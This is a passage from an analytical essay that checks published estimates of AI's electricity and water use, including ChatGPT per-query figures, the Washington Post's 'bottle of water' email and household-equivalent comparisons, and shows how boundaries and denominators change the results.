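The rest probably comes from the method. S&P starts from the installed capacity of data centres and assumes how heavily operators use it. By the IEA's figures, the world had 114 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2025 and used 48% of it on average. Every ten percentage points of use add about 100 TWh a year, so two careful analysts could easily end up that far apart. With mining removed, S&P's total would require average use of 59% to 64% of the same capacity, though S&P may well have counted a different amount.

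The American figures are closer together, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Mytton (2026) points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA extended Berkeley Lab's method to the world, so the two would share any flaw in it. The IEA also takes its server lifetimes and utilisation rates from Berkeley Lab's work. Even so, the IEA's figure for 2023 is 12% below Berkeley Lab's. Berkeley Lab has since lowered its estimates for earlier years slightly, because analysts now report fewer GPU shipments and because it changed its assumptions about inference servers. Its estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is 4.7% of US electricity. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, puts the current share at 4% to 5%. For 2030, Berkeley Lab gives 649 TWh and the IEA 426 TWh, despite their similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute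 such gaps to assumptions about future shipments.

Fewer organisations separate AI from other data-centre electricity use. Gartner expects servers optimised for AI to use 31% of its 565 TWh total for 2026, or about 175 TWh. This is less than the IEA's trend would suggest, as another year of 50% growth would take its figure from 155 TWh to more than 230 TWh. But Gartner counts AI servers wherever they are, while the IEA counts everything in AI-focused buildings. Ostrovsky reports that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and a steady 20 gigawatts would come to 175 TWh a year. These figures seem sufficient to establish the order of magnitude of AI's electricity use, but not a much more precise total.

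None of these disagreements closes the gap between the scaled-up total and the electricity data centres use. Even if AI-focused sites used only half as much electricity as the IEA estimates, every person alive would still have to send 75 messages a day to account for that electricity.

The top-down totals can't be used to test the ChatGPT figure either. Gartner's and the IEA's estimates differ by 38 TWh, more than 120 times the ChatGPT total. If Altman's figure were ten times too low, the error would be about 2% of AI-focused electricity, which is too small for any top-down estimate to detect. Streaming estimates could be checked against Netflix's own yearly figure, but an industry-wide total can't provide that check for one company's chatbot.

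### Where the rest of the electricity could go

Some of the candidates are tasks that could in principle be counted, and the table shows how many of each per day would use 155 TWh a year on their own. The energy values are Bahi's, except for the lower token value, which is Hausfather's average for his own coding work. "None given" means neither Ritchie nor Spencer and colleagues give a number.

| Use | Energy each | Number per day | Number per day that would use all 155 TWh |
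|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answers | 0.34 Wh | 2.5 billion (ChatGPT, July 2025) | 1,250 billion |
| Reasoning answers | 4.7 Wh | None given | 90 billion |
| Short videos | 124 Wh | None given | 3.4 billion |
| Tasks for a coding agent | 150 Wh | None given | 2.8 billion |
| Tokens, mostly cache reads | 53 Wh per million | 100 trillion | 8,000 trillion |
| Tokens, all newly written | 1,950 Wh per million | 100 trillion | 220 trillion |

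Agents could fill the gap with the fewest users. That would take 2.8 billion tasks a day, about one for every three people on Earth, which is implausible for 2025 but no longer absurd. Bahi calculates that a billion people each sending twenty short questions and ten agent tasks a day would use 550 TWh a year, 97% of Gartner's total for all data centres in 2026. Actual use was surely far below that. If 10 million people used coding agents 250 days a year, and each used Bahi's figure of 2,150 Wh per developer per day, the total would be 5.4 TWh, or 3.5% of the 155 TWh. The 10 million is an assumption, and the 2,150 Wh comes from two analysts' logs of their own work.

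Reasoning answers probably add less. If one in ten of the IEA's 10 billion daily queries produced a reasoning answer at 4.7 Wh, those answers would use 1.7 TWh a year, about 1% of the total. At 34 Wh, the top of Bahi's range, they would use 12 TWh.

Video is the least certain of the countable uses. Bahi's reference value for a short clip is 124 Wh, but his range runs from 4.3 Wh, for a mid-sized open model on a single chip, to 944 Wh, for a newer version of another open model. A hypothetical 100 million clips a day would therefore use 4.5 TWh a year at the reference value, and between 0.2 and 34 TWh across the range. The range comes from open models because no provider has published measurements for a leading commercial video service.

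Business traffic is the hardest to separate, because companies send requests of every kind. The last two rows of the table give a rough limit for language models. At Hausfather's average, the 100 trillion tokens a day in the BIRDS study would use about 2 TWh a year. If every token were newly written output, the most energy-intensive kind, the total would be 71 TWh, less than half of the 155 TWh. The true figure is probably much closer to 2 TWh, since many of the tokens are input or cache reads. But the study's count relies on public traffic figures from only two companies, so it could be missing a large part of business use.

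The evidence is better for training and research, though only for a few companies. Our World in Data calculates that the final training run for Grok 4 used about 0.2% of 2025's AI electricity, so even fifty runs of that size would use only a tenth. Experiments use much more than final runs. The method used to convert OpenAI's 2024 research spending into 2 to 4 TWh gives another 1.7 to 3.4 TWh for the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training models in 2025. The two total roughly 4 to 8 TWh, or 2% to 5% of the 155 TWh. If all other developers spent three times as much as these two combined, research would account for 10% to 20%. Spencer and colleagues write that the balance "has already shifted decisively from training to inference", which fits a share of that size, but they give no figure.

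Ritchie suspects that the largest use is AI that people never deliberately ask for, such as search summaries, social media recommendations, content moderation, advertising and translation, but she gives no estimate of its size. Shipment data provide some indirect evidence. Custom chips made up 27% of the seven million accelerators in Berkeley Lab's 2024 figures, and most of these chips were Google's and Meta's, in nearly equal numbers. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so a good part of this hardware may be used to choose posts and advertisements. But the same chips can also train and run chatbots, and a shipment count doesn't show how they are used. Some recommendation systems may also run on ordinary servers, which the 155 TWh doesn't include.

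Idle capacity adds to the energy of each of the other candidates. Idle machines accounted for a tenth of Google's energy per prompt. The server in the first row of the server table would draw 2 of its 3.6 kW with no work at all. Even if idle machines made ChatGPT's true total three times the chained one, the true total would still be under 1 TWh.

The text queries, the two companies' research and the hypothetical coding agents add up to 13 to 17 TWh, around a tenth of the total. The other nine tenths may be mostly recommendation systems, mostly business use or mostly other companies' research, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

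### Which total to use for which question

A chained total is the right figure for someone who wants to know how much electricity goes into answering a particular kind of request, such as a school estimating its pupils' chatbot use. The total can be both small and correct. Based on Altman's figure, if ChatGPT had stopped answering messages in 2025 and OpenAI had changed nothing else, AI-focused data centres would have used at most about 0.2% less electricity. That is a fair answer to someone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, but it doesn't show whether AI as a whole uses a lot of electricity.

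Utilities and governments need the top-down total because power stations and cables have to supply training runs, idle machines and advertising systems as well as chatbots. It is also the better guide to growth. If analysts kept counting typed messages, the per-query chain would barely register a large shift from chat to agents, but the servers that agents need would appear in shipment data. *The IEA Weighs in*, a review of the IEA's 2025 report by currentclimatedp, argues that this is why per-query figures reveal less and less about AI's overall demand.

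Confusing ChatGPT's electricity use with the total for AI produces errors in both directions. Dividing 155 TWh by the number of ChatGPT messages assigns 170 Wh to each message, which includes electricity used for other companies' training runs, videos and advertisements. Multiplying 0.34 Wh by the number of messages and calling the result "AI's electricity use" leaves out more than 99% of that use.

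The IEA asks technology companies for more systematic disclosure of their energy use. A breakdown by type of work (training, chat, agents, video, recommendations) would show where the missing nine tenths goes. Testing the ChatGPT chain would require only a published yearly electricity figure for the servers that run ChatGPT and the number of messages they answered that year.

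## Can water be scaled up in the same way?

Analysts usually estimate a chatbot's water use from its electricity use, multiplying the energy per answer by litres of water per kilowatt-hour and then by the number of answers. The water factor adds its own errors to those in the energy figure, because it depends on which water the analyst counts and where the servers are.

### From watt-hours to litres

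Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Many data centres remove that heat with cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates. The rest circulates a few more times until minerals build up and the operator discharges it. The water used in this process is called on-site water. Off-site water is used by the power stations that generate the data centre's electricity, mostly for their own cooling.

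Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mainly because it evaporates. Google consumes about 80% of the water its data centres withdraw. Power stations consume a much smaller share, because many of them return most of their cooling water to the river. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives US averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

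Their formula for consumption adds the two places together:

> water consumed = server electricity × (on-site litres per kWh + PUE × off-site litres per kWh)

They applied it to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, using averages for Microsoft's US data centres. A medium-sized request, with an answer of 150 to 300 words, was assumed to take 4 Wh at the server:

> 0.004 kWh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) ≈ 0.017 litres, or 17 ml

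Only 2.2 of the 17 ml evaporate at the data centre. At 17 ml each, about 30 requests use 500 ml of water. Li and colleagues left out the water used to make the chips because they had no public data for it, but it may be a small part of the total. In Mistral AI's life-cycle assessment, which puts a 400-token answer at 45 ml, making and transporting servers accounts for 5% of the water, according to the chart that Willison transcribed.

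### The Washington Post's bottle of water

On 18 September 2024 the Washington Post published a much larger figure. The article, by Pranshu Verma and Shelly Tan, said that GPT-4 used 519 ml of water and 0.14 kWh of electricity to write one 100-word email. It credited the calculation to Shaolei Ren, a co-author of the GPT-3 study, and said it applied to an average American data centre.

The Post then estimated the totals if one in ten working Americans, about 16 million people, sent one such email a week for a year. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) reports the results as 435,235,476 litres of water and 121,517 MWh of electricity, as much electricity as all the households in Washington, D.C. use in 20 days.

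The multiplication is correct. Dividing the litres by 519 ml per email gives 839 million emails, or 52 each for 16.1 million people. Dividing the electricity by the number of emails gives 0.145 kWh per email, which the Post evidently rounded to 0.14. The Post's figures work out to 3.7 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The US averages in Li and colleagues' GPT-3 study give a similar 3.6 if the electricity includes the data centre's overhead.

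The energy figure is the weak input. At 0.145 kWh each, the emails would use 122 GWh a year. That is 39% of the 310 GWh that Altman's figure gives for all of ChatGPT's messages at the July 2025 rate, though the emails would make up less than a thousandth of those messages.

At Altman's 0.34 Wh per email, the 839 million emails would use 285 MWh. The Post's comparison implies that D.C. households use about 6,100 MWh a day, so the emails' electricity would power them for about 70 minutes instead of 20 days. The water falls from 435 million litres to about 1 million. Even these figures may be too high, since 0.34 Wh is supposed to describe an average query and the emails are short.

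The figures became less accurate as others repeated them. Thier (2025), in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT*, changed one in ten working Americans to one in ten US residents, which would be about 34 million people instead of 16 million. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT energy emergency* presented 121,517 MWh as the result of using 2.9 Wh per query, but the article's 17 million people making 52 queries each would use about 2,600 MWh at that rate, 47 times less. It also described the water as keeping the servers cool, although on the GPT-3 study's averages only about 13% of it would evaporate at the data centre.

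### The critiques and Ren's reply

*WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025), written by an OpenAI employee in January 2025, compares the Post's energy figure with the study the Post cited. The study's figure was 4 Wh for a page of text. The Post's figure is 175 times higher per word, and hauntsaninja found no explanation for the difference.

The same essay checks the figure against prices. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.14 kWh costs 0.84 cents, while OpenAI charged 0.06 to 0.12 cents for an email of that length from GPT-4o, so the company would have lost money on electricity alone. The check is weaker for the original GPT-4, which the Post's figure described. By hauntsaninja's account, prices for models of that quality had fallen sixfold since 2023, so the same email would once have been priced at about 0.7 cents, only slightly less than the supposed electricity bill.

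The essay multiplies the factor of 175 by the sixfold fall in price and concludes that the Post was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Multiplying by the fall in price assumes that prices fell because the models became more efficient. OpenAI could also have accepted a lower profit on each token, so the factor of 175 has better support than the factor of 1,000.

Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, tries to reconstruct where the 140 Wh came from. Ren said in a podcast interview that he had extrapolated from small open models to GPT-4, which people believed had 1.8 trillion parameters. He added that writing two emails with it took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, or about 137 Wh per email. Masley's guess is that Ren started from about 5.1 Wh for an email written by Llama 3 70B and multiplied by 26, the ratio of the two parameter counts. If so, several errors compounded:

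| Suspected error | Overstates energy by |
|---|---|
| Counting all of GPT-4's parameters, when perhaps 280 billion were active for each token | 6 times |
| Scaling energy in direct proportion to the length of the answer | 1.5 times |
| Starting from test measurements less efficient than a commercial service | 4 to 20 times |
| Treating a figure for 100 to 200 words as one for 100 words | 1.5 times |
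| Together | 54 to 270 times |

Correcting for all four factors gives 0.5 to 2.6 Wh per email. This reconstruction is a conjecture, and GPT-4's design is known only from leaks. The third factor is the least certain because it comes from Oviedo and colleagues' comparisons with other public estimates. Without it, the other three combine to a 13.5-fold overestimate, and the email takes about 10 Wh. Masley's simplest objection doesn't depend on the reconstruction. GPT-4's servers drew about 10 kW, so using 140 Wh would occupy a whole server for 50 seconds to write one short email, though such servers normally handle many requests at once.

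In May 2026 Ren agreed that the 2024 estimate was tied to its time and assumptions and that people should not apply it to today's optimised systems, but he did not concede that it was wrong in 2024. He now puts an average chatbot answer at about 15 ml, with about 5 ml used in the data centre and 10 ml off site. The new estimate is well above what the companies' figures imply. At the two US averages that Li and colleagues discuss, 3.14 and 4.35 litres per kilowatt-hour, the off-site water would correspond to 2.3 to 3.2 Wh of electricity, which is seven to nine times Altman's 0.34 Wh.

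### From 519 ml to 0.26 ml

Google's figure for the median Gemini text prompt is 0.26 ml, about 2,000 times less than the Post's. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the machines' electricity use, excluding the data centre's overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average on-site water consumption at the Google data centres that run language models. Dividing the 0.26 ml by the full 0.24 Wh, including overhead, gives about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour.

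> energy: 140 Wh ÷ 0.24 Wh ≈ 580
>
> litres per kilowatt-hour: 3.7 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 3.4
>
> together: 580 × 3.4 ≈ 2,000

The factor of 3.4 comes mainly from Google leaving out the water used by power stations. Ren objected to this when the study appeared, telling The Verge, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the company was "just hiding the critical information". At the US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, power stations would add about 0.75 ml to Google's 0.26 ml, making 1.0 ml. The objection is right and matters for anyone quoting Google's figure, but the corrected figure is still only about 1/500 of the bottle.

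Elsworth and colleagues also compare figures with different boundaries. They describe their 0.26 ml as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 ml, but the 50 ml is the top of a range from Li and colleagues that includes water used at power stations. Li and colleagues' US average for GPT-3 was 2.2 ml for on-site water alone, so the comparable gap is about eightfold.

The factor of 580 has two possible sources, real gains in efficiency and an initial figure that was too high. If we credit the whole of Google's 33-fold fall in energy per prompt between May 2024 and May 2025 to newer models and better-run servers, and assume that GPT-4 in 2024 was as inefficient as Gemini's median prompt had been, the 140 Wh was still about 18 times too high. Masley's reconstruction leaves much less room for progress:

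| Part of the 2,000-fold gap | If Google's whole 33-fold gain applies | With Masley's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models and more efficient service | 33 | 2 to 11 |
| Overestimate in the 140 Wh | 18 | 54 to 270 |
| Litres per kilowatt-hour | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The split is approximate because the two figures also describe different tasks. The Post's figure is for a 100-word email, while Google's is for a median prompt of unstated length.

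Altman's post also gives a water figure of 0.000085 gallons, or 0.32 ml, per query. Divided by his 0.34 Wh, that comes to 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to Google's rate. Generating that 0.34 Wh at average US power stations would consume 1.1 ml of water, so his figure almost certainly covers only on-site cooling.

For the same electricity, the choice of boundary can change ChatGPT's yearly total by a factor of 46. This table uses 2.5 billion messages a day at 0.34 Wh and US average water factors, although many of the messages may be answered elsewhere:

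| Water counted | Per message | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's figure, probably on-site consumption | 0.32 ml | 0.29 billion litres |
| The same plus consumption at power stations | 1.4 ml | 1.3 billion litres |
| Withdrawal at power stations, without hydropower | 15 ml | 13.6 billion litres |

Even an accurate total can mislead if the writer doesn't say whether it counts water withdrawn or water consumed. Li and colleagues project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) repeats the larger range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues use by default for consumption. Counting withdrawal instead makes the footprint 11 times as large.

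### Litres in different places

The Post's 519 ml was a national average. Its state figures for the same email ranged from 235 ml in Texas to 1,468 ml in Washington state. Tom's Hardware printed 1,408 ml for Washington, probably by mistake, since the ratios in the GPT-3 study give about 1,460 ml.

Washington's figure is high because the state gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and the GPT-3 study counts evaporation from reservoirs as part of that electricity's water use. Masley calculates that leaving it out would cut Washington's water per GPT-3 request from 47.5 ml to about 5.5 ml. The same proportional cut would reduce the email's figure to about 170 ml, moving Washington from far above Texas to below it.

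He makes a consequential argument that the reservoirs would lose the same water whether or not a data centre used the power. An attributional footprint can still assign the evaporation to the electricity, but it needs an allocation rule because many reservoirs also supply farms and towns or control floods. Neither approach is standard, so analysts should state which one they used when they give a litre figure for a region with a lot of hydropower.

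A litre of water matters more in some places than in others. ISO 14046, the water-footprint standard that accompanies the ISO rules for life-cycle assessment, allows practitioners to weight water use by local scarcity. A widely used set of weights, AWARE, compares the water left in a region after human and ecosystem needs are met with the world average. The weights run from 0.1 where water is plentiful to 100 where almost none is left. *ThirstyFLOPS* (2025), a study of supercomputers, applies such weights separately to on-site and off-site water because the two often come from different regions.

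Suppose the Texas email's 235 ml evaporated in a basin with a weight of 20, and the Washington email's 1,468 ml in one with a weight of 1. The Texas email would then count as 4.7 litres-equivalent and the Washington email as 1.5, which reverses their order. These weights are invented, and a real calculation would need one for the data centre and one for each power station. The result measures pressure on water supplies, so it can't meaningfully be converted into bottles of water.

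*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites an earlier estimate that the scarcity-weighted water footprint of all US data centres was 1.29 billion cubic metres, more than twice the actual volume. The West and Southwest had roughly 20% of the servers but about 70% of the weighted footprint.

The choice of cooling technology can also change where water is consumed. Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid*, simulated data centres in Michigan and the power plants that would raise their output each hour to supply them. Air cooling nearly halved total water consumption compared with evaporative cooling. But it needed more electricity, so consumption at power plants rose by about a third, often in river basins far from the data centre. A company that reported only on-site water would therefore greatly overstate its saving. Google plans to use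 air cooling in normal operation at new data centres where water is scarce. This should reduce the strain on local water supplies, but Google's on-site figure will then cover a smaller share of its total water use.

Alston and colleagues measure the effect on each river basin as depletion, the share of its renewable supply that people consume:

> depletion = water consumed ÷ renewable supply

An extra 5 million litres a month raises depletion by five percentage points in a basin with a monthly supply of 100 million litres, and by 0.05 points in one with 10 billion. In the simulation, off-site water use per kilowatt-hour also varied by about 50% between months, as different plants met the added demand. A yearly average doesn't show this variation, or the greater harm that the same evaporation does in a dry month.

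### What a national total in litres can tell

A plain sum of litres is a meaningful volume however scarce the water is, provided every litre counts the same kind of water. Readers can compare it with other volumes, but it doesn't measure how much harm the water use does.

*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) gives the most detailed recent total. It covers 472 very large US data centres, which together use about 116 TWh of electricity a year, and estimates their water consumption at about 300 billion litres a year, with a range of 205 to 451 billion. Power generation accounts for 226 billion litres of this and on-site cooling for 74 billion. If reservoir evaporation counts as zero, the total falls to 202 billion litres.

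Separating the two kinds of water is useful for policy because local permits for cooling water address only about a quarter of the consumption, while decisions about power supply address the rest. The two also affect different regions. On-site cooling puts most pressure on basins in the West and the south-central states. Three grid regions account for 59% of the electricity-related water, and the grid regions with the heaviest burdens are often in the East. The regional pattern of on-site use is less certain, because Guidi and Dominici had no measurements for individual sites and assumed the same cooling efficiency at all of them.

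A national total also gives a sense of scale. Willison quotes an estimate by Masley that all US data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of freshwater a day in 2023, about 0.2% of national consumption. Berkeley Lab's higher factor of 4.35 litres per kilowatt-hour, applied to its own estimate of 176 TWh for that year, gives about 770 billion litres for power stations alone, or roughly 0.4%. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than two, but both put data centres' share well under 1% of the country's freshwater consumption. Neither can be used to judge whether a town with a falling water table could supply another data centre.

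Comparisons need as much care with boundaries as totals do. Guidi and Dominici liken their 300 billion litres to the residential water use of a metropolitan area of 2 to 3 million people. That is about 330 litres per person a day, roughly what homes draw from the mains. Much of that water goes back through the sewers, while the data centres' 300 billion litres is water that doesn't return.

Dividing the 300 billion litres by the 116 TWh gives 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 without reservoir evaporation. At these rates, the roughly 84 TWh that AI-focused US data centres use in a year would consume 217 billion litres, or 146 billion without reservoir evaporation. The 83 GWh estimated for US residents' chatbot messages would consume 0.22 billion litres, or 0.14 billion without reservoir evaporation.

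## What does "as much as 30,000 homes" tell the reader?

Writers who convert an electricity figure into a number of homes seldom state the electricity use per home that they divided by. That number depends on the country, year and definition they picked.

In an early example, Kolbert (2024) wrote in The New Yorker's *The Obscene Energy Demands of A.I.* that ChatGPT was answering about 200 million requests a day and using more than half a million kilowatt-hours, while the average US household used 29 kWh a day. A day later, Business Insider's *ChatGPT uses 17,000 times the amount of electricity* (2024) divided the first electricity figure by the second. Kolbert's numbers look like rounded versions of SemiAnalysis's estimate for early 2023, which was 195 million requests and 564 MWh a day. If so, the 17,000 homes figure was based on a count of servers and described ChatGPT as it was about a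 year before the articles appeared.

The 30,000 homes of 2025 came from multiplying a message count by Altman's 0.34 Wh:

| | Kolbert, March 2024 | OpenAI and Altman, mid-2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 million | 2.5 billion | 12.5 times as many |
| Energy per request | 2.5 Wh | 0.34 Wh | About a seventh |
| Electricity per day | 500 MWh | 850 MWh | 1.7 times as much |
| US homes | 17,000 | 29,500 | 1.7 times as many |

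Between 2024 and 2025, the energy figure per query fell sharply and the number of queries rose sharply, so the two changes nearly cancel in the number of homes. The 2024 energy figure combined with the 2025 message count would put ChatGPT's electricity use at about 217,000 homes, while the 2025 energy figure with the 2024 request count would put it at about 2,400.

Someone who remembers both headlines would conclude that ChatGPT's electricity use rose by 70%. The true growth could have been much larger, because part of the fall in published figures for energy per answer came from correcting an assumption about the length of answers. If each answer had already used 0.34 Wh in 2023, electricity use would have grown 12.5-fold.

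### How big is a home?

About 30,000 American homes or 95,000 German ones use 310 GWh of electricity a year. The average American home uses about 10,500 kWh a year. EIA's *Use of energy explained* attributes 43% of home electricity use in 2020 to air conditioning, space heating and water heating. That is roughly 4,500 kWh per home, more than a German home uses for everything. German households used 133 TWh in 2024, according to *Stromverbrauch der Haushalte nach Anwendungsbereichen im Jahr 2024* (2026), a chart from Umweltbundesamt, the country's environment agency. Destatis, the federal statistics office, counted about 41 million households in 2021, so the average is about 3,250 kWh per home.

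The answer depends on where the homes are. The table uses 2022 EIA figures for two US states and 2024 figures for Norway and Romania from ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. The EU average comes from Odyssee-Mure's *Electricity consumption per dwelling*, a set of European energy indicators.

| Home | Electricity per year | Homes that would use 310 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 14,774 kWh | 21,000 |
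| Norway | 13,584 kWh | 22,800 |
| United States, average | 10,500 kWh | 29,500 |
| Hawaii | 6,178 kWh | 50,200 |
| EU, average | 3,600 kWh | 86,000 |
| Germany | 3,250 kWh | 95,000 |
| Romania | 1,594 kWh | 194,000 |

The electricity is the same in every row, yet the number of homes varies ninefold. Odyssee-Mure attributes part of the difference within Europe to how much people heat with electricity. The Hawaii row has a further problem because it counts only the electricity that homes buy. In 2020 the state's homes bought 6,446 kWh on average but used 7,976, since many have solar panels.

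The definition of a home matters within one country too. BDEW's *Stromverbrauch im Haushalt 2025* (2026), a survey by Germany's energy industry association, found an average of 2,434 kWh. It left out homes that heat with electricity, have solar panels or charge an electric car. ACER puts the 2025 average at 2,330 kWh per household customer. With these figures, 310 GWh becomes 127,000 or 133,000 German homes instead of 95,000. Household size matters even more. Based on Destatis figures for 2021, the same electricity would supply 147,000 people living alone or 57,000 households of three or more.

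The average home's electricity use also changes over time. BDEW found an average of 2,660 kWh in 2020, so a service whose electricity use stayed constant for the next five years would have grown 9% when measured in German homes, because the homes used less.

Counting people instead of homes also means choosing whether to include electricity used by factories, shops and offices. Our World in Data's figure of 6,200 kWh per EU resident covers the whole economy, as does the US average of about twice that. For homes alone, Cyprus Mail's *EU household energy consumption continues three year downward trend* (2026) reports Eurostat data showing that EU households used 9.54 million terajoules of energy in 2024, 26.9% of it electricity. That comes to 713 TWh, or about 1,580 kWh for each of roughly 450 million people.

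A third choice is whether to count only electricity or all energy. Ostrovsky writes that training Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Epoch AI's estimate for that training run is also 310 GWh, which would be 77,500 kWh per resident. The comparison works only if the town's total includes petrol, gas and the fuel that industry burns.

| What each person's share includes | kWh per person per year | People who would use 310 GWh |
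|---|---|---|
| All energy, United States | 77,500 | 4,000 |
| Electricity in all sectors, United States | 12,400 | 25,000 |
| Electricity in all sectors, EU | 6,200 | 50,000 |
| Electricity at home, United States (2.5 people per home) | 4,200 | 74,000 |
| Electricity at home, EU | 1,580 | 196,000 |

A writer could therefore describe 310 GWh as the electricity use of a small town or a fair-sized city without an arithmetical mistake. The writer has just as much freedom in choosing the period, since 310 GWh is what 29,500 US homes use in a year or 10.8 million use in a day. The Washington Post's comparison of a year of emails with 20 days of electricity use by D.C. households shows how easily a writer can mix two periods.

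### Worldwide users, American homes

Even with an agreed definition of a home, a reader could easily take "30,000 US homes" to mean the electricity that Americans use on chatbots. The messages came from around the world, and the 13% that Americans sent would take only as much electricity as about 3,900 US homes use.

Dividing by users avoids the mismatch, because the users and the messages both come from the whole world. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so each accounts for 0.44 kWh a year. An average American home uses that much in 22 minutes and an average German one in about 70. The headline's 30,000 homes use as much electricity as the chatbot use of 700 million people, or about 24,000 users per home.

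A national share makes sense if both numbers refer to the same country. American ChatGPT messages use about 41 GWh a year, or 0.001% of US electricity. All ChatGPT messages use about 0.001% of the 31,800 TWh that Our World in Data reports for world electricity generation. The shares match because the United States accounts for about 13% of both the messages and the world's electricity.

Dividing a worldwide total by one country's electricity use creates the same mismatch. Germany used 464 TWh in 2024, according to BDEW's *Stromverbrauch in Deutschland* (2025), so 310 GWh is 0.07% of that. This share doesn't measure German chatbot use, because the 310 GWh includes messages from the rest of the world.

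### Seconds of television

Comparisons that make AI's electricity use look small need the same checks. Google compared its figure of 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt with less than nine seconds of television. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* noted that the figure leaves out image and video requests as well as training. Our World in Data describes the same 0.24 Wh as ten seconds of television or under a second of microwave use. It would also run a 10-watt bulb for 86 seconds, so a writer can make the time shorter or longer by choosing a more or less powerful appliance.

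Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *GPTFootprint*, built a side panel for ChatGPT that converts a person's use into cups of water and hours of running a light bulb. Here too, the result depends on the reference object, since the same electricity runs a 10-watt bulb six times as long as a 60-watt one.

Google's nine seconds imply a television of about 100 watts. A reasoning answer at Bahi's reference value of 4.7 Wh would run the same set for almost three minutes, and a coding agent's 150 Wh task would run it for an hour and a half. Google's comparison is fair for a short text question, but someone who spends the day running agents can't use it to judge their own consumption.

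Multiplying such a comparison repeats, on a small scale, the error of calculating a national total from a median query. The Washington Post equated 100 questions with microwaving a burrito, which Garland and Heneghan criticised. The comparison multiplied the energy of a median query, equal to one second of microwave use, by 100, but a total has to be calculated from the mean.

The choice of denominator can make a figure look smaller as well as larger. Our World in Data calculates that the average EU resident's daily electricity use, 17,000 Wh, equals 6,800 queries with long inputs at 2.5 Wh each. According to an endnote, the 17,000 Wh includes industry and commerce. Home electricity alone is about 4,300 Wh a day, or roughly 1,700 such queries. A few such queries are still trivial by this measure, though their share is about four times larger.

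Ostrovsky finds that an average American household would need to send over 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. This comparison suits ordinary chat, but it is a poor one for a software developer, whose agents use 2,150 Wh on a working day by Bahi's estimate. That is 7% of an American home's daily electricity and 24% of a German home's.

Equivalents can also mislead when they cover a bundle of tasks. MIT Technology Review's 2025 article described a charity runner who asks a chatbot 15 questions, makes ten images and generates three five-second videos. The total was 2.9 kWh, enough to run a microwave for over three and a half hours. Masley's *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* breaks this into 29 Wh for the questions, 12 Wh for the images and 2,832 Wh for the videos. Video accounted for about 98% of the total. The questions and images alone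 would run the microwave for only about three minutes, so the total is about 70 times too high for a reader who does the same tasks without the videos.

### Do equivalents help readers?

Few readers have any sense of how much a gigawatt-hour is, which is the main argument for comparing it with something familiar. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which such comparisons improved people's recall of numbers, their estimates and their ability to spot errors. In one experiment, the benefit to comprehension lasted up to six weeks.

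They then compared ways of putting dollar amounts in news articles into context. One was a fixed rule that divided every amount by the US population. Another chose a reference related to the article's subject, so that $100 million of baseball salaries became 4% of the league's total pay. Participants acting as editors rated the two about equally on average, and a mix of methods beat any single one. The ratings reflect what people think would help readers, which is weaker evidence than a test of what readers understood.

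Boyce-Jacino and colleagues ran four experiments on government spending, according to an abstract on Newswise. People struggled with the difference between millions and billions. When the researchers rescaled the amounts to thousands or less, participants ranked the programmes more accurately and were more sensitive to the ratios between them. Gaskell quotes the researchers as saying the effect persisted even when they divided by an arbitrary unit instead of the population.

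That last result probably carries over to household equivalents. "17,000 homes" and "30,000 homes" should be easier to compare than 500 and 850 MWh a day, even for a reader who doesn't know how much electricity a home uses. But if an arbitrary unit works nearly as well, the gain comes from the smaller number, not from understanding the unit. That reader could rank two services correctly and still not know whether either uses much electricity.

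Public knowledge of home energy use is poor. In *Simple interventions can correct misperceptions of home energy use*, Marghetis, Attari and Landy report severe biases in public estimates of energy use, with errors at both ends of the scale. They also found in a randomised experiment that simple interventions could reduce these biases.

People also struggle to judge chatbots' energy use. *From Perception to Action* (2026) surveyed 77 chatbot users. About half said they were well aware of language models' energy use, but 88.3% misjudged it. One question asked how many ChatGPT prompts equal a full charge of an iPhone 14. The battery holds about 13 Wh, or roughly 40 prompts at 0.34 Wh each, but the answers were scattered and a quarter of participants chose 100. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to think that comparisons with phone charges help people understand energy use.

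Presentation affects judgement even when the information is identical. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* compares two descriptions of American wealth. In one, the richest tenth holds about three times as much as everyone else together. In the other, the average member of that tenth holds 27 times as much as the average person outside it. Both describe the same distribution, but readers of the second were more willing to support redistribution. "30,000 homes" and "0.44 kWh per user" are also two forms of one fact, so a similar shift in opinion seems likely.

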